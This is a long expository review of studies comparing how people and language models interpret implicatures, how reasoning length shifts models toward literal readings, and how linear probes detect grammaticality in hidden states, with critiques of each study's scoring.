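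Both models made no errors on "some" and on numerals. They had more trouble with Levinson's M-based implicatures, where an unusual wording suggests an unusual situation. For example, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" is supposed to suggest that she didn't paint it. Kang acknowledges that a reader could reasonably conclude only that we don't know whether she did. A model that disagrees with the answer key on such items may therefore still have understood the sentence.

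### Mistakes like people's

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer represented a different kind of error, because two groups can have the same accuracy and make quite different mistakes. In one question, Nate is leaving when his wife points at a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage with him. One wrong answer interprets her literally, as wanting to know his plans, and another is that she wants him to bring his friends over.

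The questions covered seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and white lies, and 374 people had already answered them. People usually chose the intended meaning, sometimes the literal one and rarely anything else. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the same pattern but chose the literal meaning more often than people did. The smallest models did no better than chance. Even the best models had trouble with humour, irony and replies that flout one of Grice's maxims.

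The researchers also tested 30 more people and the three best models without the stories, showing them only the speaker's words and the question. Without this context, accuracy fell most on irony for both people and models, and much less on metaphor and indirect requests. This makes sense, because readers can't tell that "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic unless they know that the speaker's children are fighting in the back seat.

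However, the models may have used the stories differently from people. On most tasks, they still did fairly well when the researchers shuffled the words in each story. This suggests that the models relied partly on individual words, such as "angry", without working out who did what. Nobody gave the shuffled stories to people, who would probably have found them difficult.

### GPT-4's score above every participant

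Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023) concluded in *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?* that it does. They wrote 20 dialogues, most of which broke one of Grice's maxims, and asked people and models to interpret each one. Two of the researchers graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the third settled disagreements. The study appeared in a journal in June 2025, but the models it tested date from August 2023.

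| Participant or group | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.80 |
| Best human participant | 4.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.10 |
| Google's Bard | 3.75 |
| GPT-3 | 3.25 |
| 71 mostly Serbian participants | 2.80 |
| 76 American native speakers | 2.34 |
| GPT-2 | 1.05 |

Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025) called it "daring and presumptuous" even to ask the question. The scoring is a more specific problem. An answer earned a 5 if it identified the difficulty that the broken maxim created in the conversation. In one of the article's examples, a man invites a woman up to see his butterfly collection, and she replies that she has a boyfriend. A participant who wrote "she's turning him down" would have understood her, but might not have received full marks without explaining why her reply seemed irrelevant.

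The article's comments suggest that this happened. Bojić and colleagues write that GPT-3 often went directly to the implications of what someone said without identifying the source of the difficulty. They treat this as a shortcoming, but listeners also go directly to what a speaker means. They praise GPT-4 for naming "ambiguous language" as the source of a problem, which is closer to linguistic analysis than to ordinary understanding.

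The human scores are also implausibly low. A 3 meant understanding the literal meaning but missing the implications, so an average of 2.34 would mean that a typical American had trouble with even the literal meaning of short English dialogues. More likely, many participants wrote brief answers or lost marks for speculating. The Serbian group was mostly young, had passed an advanced English test and took part at a university, which may be why it outscored the native speakers.

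The study therefore shows that GPT-4 was better than most people at writing the kind of explanation the graders wanted. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was better at choosing the intended meaning. It also can't measure rates of enrichment, because the graders marked the answers for quality and nobody counted how often each group adopted a particular reading.

### Right answers without the utterance

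A study from July 2026 found that some models can get high scores for recognising an implicature without seeing what the speaker said. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures:

- 46 involving "some", from recorded telephone conversations
- 31 from *Wall Street Journal* articles, where a reader has to infer how two sentences are connected
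- 144 from invented two-line dialogues
- 50 from real telephone conversations

For example, a speaker says that "some places" really "nail them for tax", and the proposed interpretation is that some but not all places do. The models judged each interpretation true or false. In a control experiment, the researchers asked about each interpretation without the utterance or its context. The table shows the share of interpretations that people and two of the models accepted.

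| Source of implicatures | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, no utterance | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, no utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Invented dialogues | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Real conversations | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The researchers focus on the largest and most recent models in each family. The best of these matched people on "some" and in newspaper text. But even the top scores in conversation fell well short of people's. They were 0.81 on the invented dialogues, from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning function on, and 0.60 on the real conversations, from Llama.

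The control makes both conclusions less certain. Llama accepted every interpretation of "some" without seeing the utterances. It could do this because a statement like "some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is probably true regardless of what anyone said. For conversational implicatures, Llama accepted slightly more interpretations without the utterances than with them.

Every interpretation proposed in the test was one that the utterance really implied, so the right answer was always "true", and a model that called everything true would get a perfect score. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 0.00 on all four kinds of implicature, so it favoured "false" every time. Another small model, Qwen 3 4B, scored 0.78 on the real conversations, the same as people and far above GPT-5.4, but it may just have been more likely to favour "true". On the invented dialogues, it accepted 59% of the interpretations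 when the utterance was shown and 91% when it was not.

This problem affects any accuracy score for implicature. A right answer shows that the model inferred something from the utterance only if it would have answered differently without the utterance. Researchers can check this by removing the utterance, as here, or by testing the same interpretation with two utterances, only one of which implies it. Ruis and colleagues used both replies that meant yes and replies that meant no, and they found no words that gave the answers away when they looked for them. Their scores are therefore less open to this objection.

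The change in score between conditions is more informative than either score alone. On the invented dialogues, showing the models the exchange raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.26 and lowered Llama's by 0.11, although their final scores were almost equal. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 gained 0.18 but still scored below Llama. So GPT-5.4 seems to have made better use of what the speakers said. The comparison is imperfect because the control also changed the wording of the question, and a score near 1.00 has little room to rise.

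The comparison with people is less exact than the table suggests. Participants rated how likely each interpretation was from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the ratings to z-scores. They counted an implicature as recognised if its average z-score was above zero, meaning that people tended to rate it above their own average. Half of the test items also included a remark that cancelled the implicature, which lowered participants' average ratings. A participant whose ratings averaged 3.5 could therefore help an interpretation count as recognised by giving it a 4, the middle of the scale, while a model had to call it true. Nobody asked people to judge the interpretations without the utterances. People probably do better than the models in real conversations, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

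### How often models enrich different words

People readily take "some" to mean "not all", but they are much less likely to take "warm" to mean "not hot". Linguists call this variation across weak words scalar diversity, and researchers can use it to test whether the rate at which a model draws such inferences also depends on the word.

In May 2026, Cho tested implicature in three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The test used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, with 100 sentences for each pair. For the pair "good" and "excellent", for example, Cho directly compared the probabilities the models gave to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Cho also used prompts to ask the models either whether "The movie is not excellent" could be concluded from "The movie is good", or which of the two sentences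 could be.

Prompting usually produced more enriched readings than direct measurement, with a few exceptions among the smaller Flan-T5 models. Across individual items, the results of the two methods were only weakly correlated, typically between 0.10 and 0.25, and some correlations were slightly negative.

Direct measurement is less reliable for implicature than for grammar. The two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair express the same message, so a difference in probability mostly reflects their form. "The movie is excellent" and "The movie is not excellent" express opposite messages, so their probabilities also depend on how often people say each one, as well as on the extra word in the second. A low probability for the second is therefore poor evidence that the model takes "good" literally.

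Cho scores an enriched reading as accurate, which makes sense only if the goal is to choose the intended meaning. A model that took "warm" to exclude "hot" every time would score 100% but be quite unlike people. When the Qwen2 models had to choose between two conclusions, they gave practically the same answer for all 60 pairs of words under eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt. But the enriched conclusion was always option 1, so a model that tended to choose the first option would produce the same result without interpreting either sentence.

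When the models judged one conclusion at a time, their rates varied from word to word. Cho arranged the 60 pairs in order of how strongly they invite enrichment and measured how steeply the rate fell along the list. A steady fall from 100% to 0% would give a slope of about −1.7 percentage points per pair. A model that always enriched the first 30 and never the rest would have a slope of −2.5. Flan-T5 Large had a slope of −2.37 with two of the prompts. If these are percentage points, as their size suggests, the model enriched most words either nearly always or nearly never. Finding out whether models and people enrich the same words most would need a word-by-word comparison, which the slope doesn't provide.

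Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, compared the strength of people's and a model's inferences more directly. Their August study used 60 sentences about abilities, half with "even" and half with "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not much of a cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he has an unusual skill. These inferences are closely related to scalar implicature, because the listener compares Mike with other people the speaker might have mentioned. 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rated the ability of the person in the sentence from 1 to 5.

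| | Average with "even" | Average with "only" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

The model's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's, but farther. The gap between "even" and "only" was about 3.6 points for the model and 2.2 for people. Reversing the rating scale or turning it from horizontal to vertical did not remove the gap for the model or people.

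Llama gave "only" a 5 in every run, with 20 runs for each sentence and layout. Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and Llama's answers hardly became more varied. Raising the temperature has little effect when nearly all the probability is on one answer. So ChatGPT's uniform answers in 2023 were not peculiar to that chatbot. But this study tested one model on one kind of inference, so it can't show how common the problem is among current models.

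### Whether models change their minds

A speaker can cancel an implicature, and a listener should then stop believing it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this by adding a cancelling remark to each item. In one telephone conversation, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker's household plays golf near home, until someone adds, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." They counted a success whenever the remark made the model less likely to accept the original interpretation, and for people they checked whether the average rating fell.

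| Source of implicatures | People | Qwen 3 32B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Newspaper | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Invented dialogues | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Real conversations | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

Qwen 3 32B came close to people except in the real conversations. Its interpretations clearly depended on context, unlike ChatGPT's answers about the poem.

GPT-5.4's low scores are harder to interpret. The researchers could compute exact probabilities for Qwen, but for GPT-5.4 they had to ask the question ten times and count the answers. If GPT-5.4 rejected an interpretation all ten times before the cancelling remark, its count of acceptances was already zero and could not fall. This probably happened often in the real conversations, where it had accepted only 44% of the interpretations. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature, GPT-5.4's score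 rose only to 0.50, and it seems unlikely that the model failed to understand half of these denials.

Exact probabilities create the opposite problem, because even a tiny fall in probability counts as a success. The smallest Qwen 3 model rejected every interpretation from the start, yet it scored 0.52 on the real conversations, about what random changes would produce. The two kinds of model therefore can't be compared by their scores.

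The researchers also concluded that models are better at keeping a belief than at changing one. When they added irrelevant remarks to the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept the same verdict on 94% of them. But a model can also pass this test by giving the same answer whatever the input. The smallest Qwen 3 model had a perfect score because it always favoured "false".

Cancellation also tests a fairly obvious kind of context. "I think they all do that now" practically states that "not all" is wrong, whereas a listener told that some people hated a poem has to consider why a kind speaker might say less than she knows. None of these studies used the poem or the beach stories, so we don't know whether newer models respond to tact, or to the question a speaker is answering, as people do. A closer test would also compare the size of the shift, because a model whose acceptance rate falls from 90%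 to 89% after a cancellation has moved in the right direction but still accepts the implicature almost as often as before.

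## What happens to implicatures when a model reasons before it answers?

Psychologists disagree about whether it takes effort to understand "some" as "not all". On Levinson's default account, listeners draw the inference automatically and cancel it if it conflicts with the context. On Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, listeners start with the literal meaning and enrich it only when the result seems worth the extra effort. Many chat models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much. Researchers can therefore study a similar question in models by varying how much the same model reasons.

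### Effort or default in people

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested the two accounts with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true on the literal reading and false on the enriched one. If enrichment is the default, people who answer "true" must first have dropped the enriched reading, so "true" should take at least as long as "false". If enrichment takes effort, "false" should take longer. (Levinson had not made this prediction about timing himself.)

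When the researchers told participants which reading of "some" to use, people were slower and less accurate with "some but not all". The difference remained when both readings called for the same response, so slowness to say "false" doesn't fully explain it. People who chose the "some but not all" reading without instructions also took longer. In the last experiment, participants chose this reading more often when they had more time to answer.

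Another way to test for effort is to give people a second task at the same time. De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, had 56 students memorize a pattern of dots while they judged ten sentences such as "Some oaks are trees". The students rejected an average of 7.89 of the ten when the pattern was simple and 7.32 when it was complicated. The effect is small, but the harder pattern did not make them worse at judging ordinary sentences. Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues, in *Scalar inferences and cognitive load*, count at least three replications.

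They also describe an experiment on "or" by Chevallier and colleagues. People saw a string of letters containing both an A and a B and judged the sentence "There is an A or a B". They enriched "or" 20% of the time when the letters disappeared after a second, 25% when the letters stayed on screen, and 48% when they also had to wait three seconds before answering.

However, van Tiel, Marty and colleagues found no significant effect of time when they tested seven words in this way. In their own memory experiment, having to remember a harder pattern reduced enrichment of "some", "or" and "try" but not of "low" or "scarce". They suggest that the effort goes into processing negative information such as "not all", and that enrichment itself may not take much effort.

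Eye-tracking experiments also give mixed results. Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun, in *Scales and scalarity*, review experiments in which people heard instructions such as "Click on the girl who has some of the balls". In some experiments, people looked immediately at the girl who had some but not all of the balls, as the default account predicts, while in others they took longer. *'But' Implicatures* cites a study in which people with more working memory were more likely to take "some" literally, perhaps because they were better at suppressing the enriched reading.

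In *Slowdowns in scalar implicature processing*, Ronderos and Noveck (2023) found that the delay in Bott and Noveck's task fades over a session. By the end, people gave enriched answers about as quickly as literal ones, but they slowed down again when the experimenters introduced a second speaker. Part of the effort therefore seems to go into working out what a particular speaker means. The simple default account fits the results of these true-or-false tasks poorly, but the evidence doesn't show that every implicature takes a fixed amount of extra effort.

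### What the accounts predict for a model

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applied both accounts to models. If enrichment takes effort and reasoning supplies it, a model that reasons more should enrich more. If a model enriches by default and uses its reasoning to check what the words strictly mean, it should enrich "some" and "or" less as it reasons more. It should still get better at indirect answers, because it can only work out their meaning by inference. The researchers also considered that reasoning might strengthen whatever tendency a model already has, so that small and large models would change in opposite directions.

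The analogy with people is loose. Participants in the human experiments had a few more seconds, while a model may write thousands of words.

Earlier studies that asked models to reason step by step seemed to conflict. Kou and colleagues note that a step-by-step prompt with five worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy to 86.5%, about the same as people's, on the yes-or-no exchanges collected by Ruis and colleagues. But a study in Korean found that step-by-step prompts encouraged literal interpretations. Both results could be right if the effect of reasoning depends on the kind of implicature.

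### The same model with more reasoning

Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and changed only how much it reasoned. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, suits this experiment well because researchers can switch off its reasoning with almost no other change to the input. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must answer whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the enriched answer and "no" is the literal one.

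The table shows how many percentage points the share of enriched answers rose or fell with reasoning. The last column shows the change in accuracy on indirect answers. Figures in italics are not statistically significant.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | *+6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | *+2.5* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | *+3.2* |
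| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | *+6.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | *+1.9* | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | *+4.4* | *+5.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | *+10.6* | *+2.5* |

For GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, the comparison is between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, because these models can't turn reasoning off completely.

In 30 of 40 open models, enriched readings of "some", "or" or both fell significantly. They rose in four, showed no significant change in five, and changed only in the yes–no format in one. A fall on either word was enough for a model to count among the 30, but chance alone would produce only about two such models out of 40. A bigger reservation is that the models are not independent. At least 18 are Qwen models or were developed from one, so the 30 may partly reflect traits shared within that family.

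The main comparison used only 26 to 33 items per word, but the result held with 300. On the larger set, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of enriched readings by 37.7 points for both words.

Other inferences mostly held steady or improved. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B was 17.5 points more accurate on one collection of indirect answers and 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language. It also improved by 22.2 points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted, as "Ann's brother left" takes for granted that Ann has a brother. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on the same collection of indirect answers and on a second collection of presuppositions, and none got significantly worse on either. Unlike with "some" and "all", Qwen3-8B enriched the weaker word in pairs such as "good" and "excellent" slightly more often when it reasoned (10.4% with reasoning, 4.9% without).

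### A tendency to say yes or no

"No" was the literal answer to the original question, so a model that said "no" more often after reasoning would look more literal even if its interpretation hadn't changed. Kou and colleagues checked for this by asking instead whether the speaker had left it open that not all teenagers criticize Guy, which makes "no" the enriched answer. Reasoning then raised Qwen3-8B's enriched answers by 22.7 points. Since reasoning made the model say "no" more often to both questions, the original figures for Qwen3-8B probably exaggerate the change in interpretation.

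They also asked a three-way question, which avoids yes–no bias: given the first sentence, must the second be true, may it be true, or must it be false? Qwen3-8B's enriched answers still fell by 34.0 points for "some", and 21 of the 24 models tested became more literal on at least one word. But this question sounds like a logic exercise, and "may be true" is the correct answer if the question is about what strictly follows. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how a model would understand a speaker in conversation.

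The same checks change how we should interpret Claude's results. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the enriched answer more often in the yes–no format but less often in the three-way format. Much of the yes–no rise was a general shift towards "yes", since the model also said "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave slightly more enriched answers under both yes–no questions and hardly changed in the three-way format. DeepSeek-V4 took only the original yes–no test, so we don't know how much of its rise is genuine.

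GPT-5's result is more secure. At high reasoning effort, it said "yes" more often when it was not shown the speaker's sentence. That tendency should have made its judgements look more enriched, but they became more literal. Its successor, GPT-5.4, became more literal only for "or".

### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out where the answer changes, Kou and colleagues cut a model's reasoning text after a certain number of tokens, marked it as finished and made the model answer. They did this at successive points in the same text. The figures for Qwen3-8B on "some" were:

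| Reasoning text kept | Enriched answers |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| First 128 tokens | 52.0% |
| All of it | 1.1% |

The first figure is close to the model's 38.8% with reasoning switched off, so forcing an answer does not seem to distort the result much at that point. The results for "or" followed the same pattern. In 67.4% of the texts for "some", the model gave the enriched answer at one or more of the cuts and the literal answer at the end. A text counted even if the model gave the enriched answer at only one of as many as eight cuts, so some of these texts may show only a brief change of answer, and the averages are more convincing evidence.

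Kou and colleagues think the results fit the default account better than the effort account, but Qwen3-8B doesn't fit either very well. Without reasoning, it gave the enriched answer only about a third of the time, which is hardly a default in Levinson's sense. The researchers use "default" just to mean the answer a model gives without reasoning. Qwen3-8B's enriched answers rose over the first 128 tokens, as the effort account predicts, and only the later fall looks like cancellation. Qwen3-32B fits the default account better, because its enriched answers fell from the start, by 17 points after 128 tokens and 57 by the end.

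Cutting the text shows which answer the model gives when it has to continue from an unfinished text, at a point where it would not normally answer. It does not reveal an interpretation hidden inside the model. Some models do this poorly. Qwen3.5-9B gave an invalid answer at one or more cuts in 1,163 of 1,800 texts, and the researchers had to exclude those texts.

The wording of the reasoning offers few clues to what causes the change. Kou and colleagues expected words such as "technically" to come just before a model switched to the literal reading, but this happened in only about a fifth of the Qwen3-8B texts that switched. The content of the reasoning does seem to matter. When they began Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intended, it enriched "some" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it reasoned normally. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning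 gave 11.5%, and one about strict logical meaning gave 5.1%. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-8B. A model can evidently reason at length and still enrich, so the amount of reasoning does not fully explain the change.

### Where the literal habit comes from

Kou and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training. The model suits this comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the intermediate versions. All versions answered without reasoning first, so these figures show the tendencies they acquired in training.

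| Version of OLMo-3 | Enriched "some" | Enriched "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning texts | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| After further training on preferred answers | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 42.4% |
| Base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 78.2% | 77.8% |

The largest drop came when the model learned to imitate written reasoning. The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, would be the cause, but it had no such effect when the developers applied it directly to the base model. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning texts contain a lot of mathematics and logic, where "some" means "at least one", but nobody has tested this.

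The pattern differed in other models. In Tülu-3, enriched readings of "some" fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during training on preferred answers and stayed there during later reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also learned from reasoning texts, yet it enriched "some" 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. Learning to imitate reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model interpret "some" literally. Successive versions of a model differ in several ways, so these comparisons can suggest a cause but not establish it.

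### How this compares with people

More time made people enrich more in Bott and Noveck's experiment and in the one on "or", whereas full-length reasoning made most of these models enrich less. The tasks were different and Kou and colleagues tested no new participants, so this contrast doesn't establish that models and people work in opposite ways. A panel of annotators checked some of the materials and answers, but nobody measured how often people enrich the main test items.

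That gap is serious because some of the items are odd. In one, a speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. If "some" means "not all", the answer is yes. But it seems unlikely that many people would answer yes, and Qwen3 answered no after reasoning. On items like this one, a more literal model's answers may well be closer to people's.

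The researchers also wrote new sentences like the one about elephants, which allow a rougher comparison with earlier experiments. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 96.7% of the underinformative ones, while adults in earlier studies rejected between 54% and 100% of such sentences. This is a large difference from people, but the model already accepted so many of the sentences that reasoning could hardly make it more literal, so they are of little use for measuring the effect of reasoning.

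They also adapted the memory experiments by placing 2,048 words of irrelevant text before each item, with reasoning switched off. Enriched readings fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B, so the models did not consistently show an effect like the one in people.

### When a literal answer is reasonable

*Some Differences in Some* found that when people judge sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", some always take "some" literally, others always read it as "some but not all", and others switch from sentence to sentence. A model that answers literally is therefore answering as some competent speakers do.

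The inference from "some" to "not all" also depends on the speaker knowing the facts. Someone who reads "Some teenagers criticize Guy" with no context can't tell whether the speaker has asked all the teenagers, so leaving the question open is reasonable. A literal answer is harder to defend when the speaker clearly knows. Kou and colleagues tested this with scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only a few. Their annotators always considered "some" misleading in the first case and fine in the second.

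Qwen3-32B barely distinguished the two cases even with reasoning, with a gap of 4.2 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap shrank from 84.0 points at low reasoning effort to 62.5 at high effort. This is better evidence of a loss than the drop in enriched readings, because here the context favours one reading and more reasoning made the model less responsive to that context. However, this evidence comes from a single model.

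If a programmer writes that "some of the tests failed", an assistant that tends to read literally may waste time checking whether they all did. But it may also be quicker to notice when a speaker withdraws an implicature. On Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' items about "some", reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's recognition of implicatures from 100% to 65.2% but raised its recognition of cancellations from 46.4% to 94.2%.

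Any comparison with people now has to state how much the model reasoned. On the same 300 items, Qwen3-8B enriched "some" 38.8% of the time with reasoning off and 1.1% with full reasoning. In a smaller test, it did so 66.7% of the time when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 128 tokens. Depending on the setting, a researcher could argue that the model resembles people or that it doesn't. Comparisons between generations of models have the same problem. The February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which always enriched "some" and almost never enriched "or", gave one-word answers with no written reasoning. If a later model answers differently after reasoning, researchers would have to test it with reasoning off to know whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

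## Do models represent grammaticality separately from probability?

Neither a model's answers about grammaticality nor the probabilities it assigns to sentences reflect only the grammar it has learned. The answers also depend on how well it handles questions, and the probabilities also depend on how common a sentence's message is.

In 2026, two groups of researchers instead looked for grammaticality in the numbers a model computes before producing its output. If those numbers separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones regardless of their probability, then Katzir's claim that language models lack the distinction is too strong.

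### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state of a sentence's last token, usually a full stop, can contain information about the whole sentence, because the model combines each token with the ones before it.

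A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to extract one fact from a hidden state, such as whether the sentence is grammatical. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1, 0.5, −2) with $b$ = 0.3. The total would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the probe would give the sentence a 69% chance of being grammatical. Researchers adjust the weights, but not the language model, until the probe labels a set of training sentences as accurately as possible.

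Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could learn some grammar from the labelled sentences, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. A linear probe can only weight and add numbers the model has already computed. It might still learn to detect something other than grammaticality, such as length if the ungrammatical training sentences happened to be shorter. Researchers therefore test it on sentences from other sources with other kinds of error.

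Even a probe that passes such tests shows only that the hidden state encodes the information. The model may not use that information when it predicts the next word.

### Training on scrambled sentences

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell original sentences from damaged copies, without using any linguist's judgements. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. One shuffled sentence reads "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come".

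Some originals may contain errors, and deleting a word sometimes leaves a grammatical sentence. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check a sample, and it judged about 94% of the damaged sentences unacceptable.

They trained probes for six open base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the layer that worked best on held-out scrambled sentences. They then tested the probes on three English collections that linguists and other researchers had put together:

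- BLiMP, which consists of minimal pairs
- CoLA, a set of single sentences with a label for each
- SyntaxGym, a smaller set of test sentences

The table compares the probes with the average log probability per token. The first row is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher. The other rows show how often a randomly chosen good sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are 95% confidence intervals for a typical model and for the model whose probe did worst.

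| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, probability | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, mixed | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, mixed | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, mixed | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probes did better than probability in every row, though only barely on pairs for OLMo-3. Their advantage was generally largest on the mixed sentences. The comparison is slightly unfair to probability because Wang and colleagues did not correct for word frequency, as SLOR does. But even with such corrections, probability separated mixed sentences poorly in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

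The overall pattern has some exceptions. In all six models, probability did better than the probe on pairs involving ellipsis and on agreement in words such as "themselves". For Llama-3.1-8B, probability scored 0.86 on ellipsis and the probe scored 0.78. On words like "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context, the probe scored higher, at 0.80 to 0.68.

The probes' success is surprising because few real errors look like shuffled text. "The cats licked itself", for example, has normal word order and only one wrong word. In the other direction, probes trained on BLiMP's subtle errors separated the original sentences from the scrambled ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. Subtle and crude errors therefore seem to affect the hidden state in similar ways.

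### Plausibility and probability

A probe that detected anything odd about a sentence would also do well on these tests. Wang and colleagues therefore tried their probes on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. Probability was substantially better than the probes at picking out the more plausible sentence. The probes thus responded more to form than to meaning, while probability reflected both.

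The probe scores correlated weakly or moderately with the sentences' log probabilities, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. A weak correlation alone doesn't show that the probes measure something other than probability, since a bad measure of probability would also correlate weakly with it. But a bad measure of probability should not predict grammaticality better than probability itself does. Giving the probes the log probability as an extra input also did not consistently improve their performance.

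The hidden states also contain information about probability. When the researchers trained a separate linear probe to estimate log probability from the last token, it accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation. The grammaticality and probability probes apply different weights to the same hidden states.

The probes also classified single sentences more accurately than the models did when prompted with worked examples. The comparison is weak because base models are not trained to answer questions.

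### From English to six other languages

Wang and colleagues then applied the English probes to other languages without retraining them. The table shows how often a random good sentence scored higher than a random bad one, for the largest and smallest of the four models tested.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
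| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the probe transfers clearly to every language, so it is unlikely to have relied on particular English words. In the small Llama model, the transfer is slight except in Swedish and Russian. Probability outperformed the probe in all four models at identifying the grammatical sentence in Dutch minimal pairs.

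Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the models' training text. But they tested these probes only in Llama-3.2-1B, where even the English probe transferred poorly, and trained them on linguistic test sentences instead of scrambled text. The difference may therefore have little to do with English.

### A probe made from two averages

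Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}, \qquad p(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state of a new sentence, shifted so that the hidden states average zero. The probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. Because $\theta$ comes from a single subtraction, it is less likely to reflect accidents of the training sentences than weights tuned to reduce errors.

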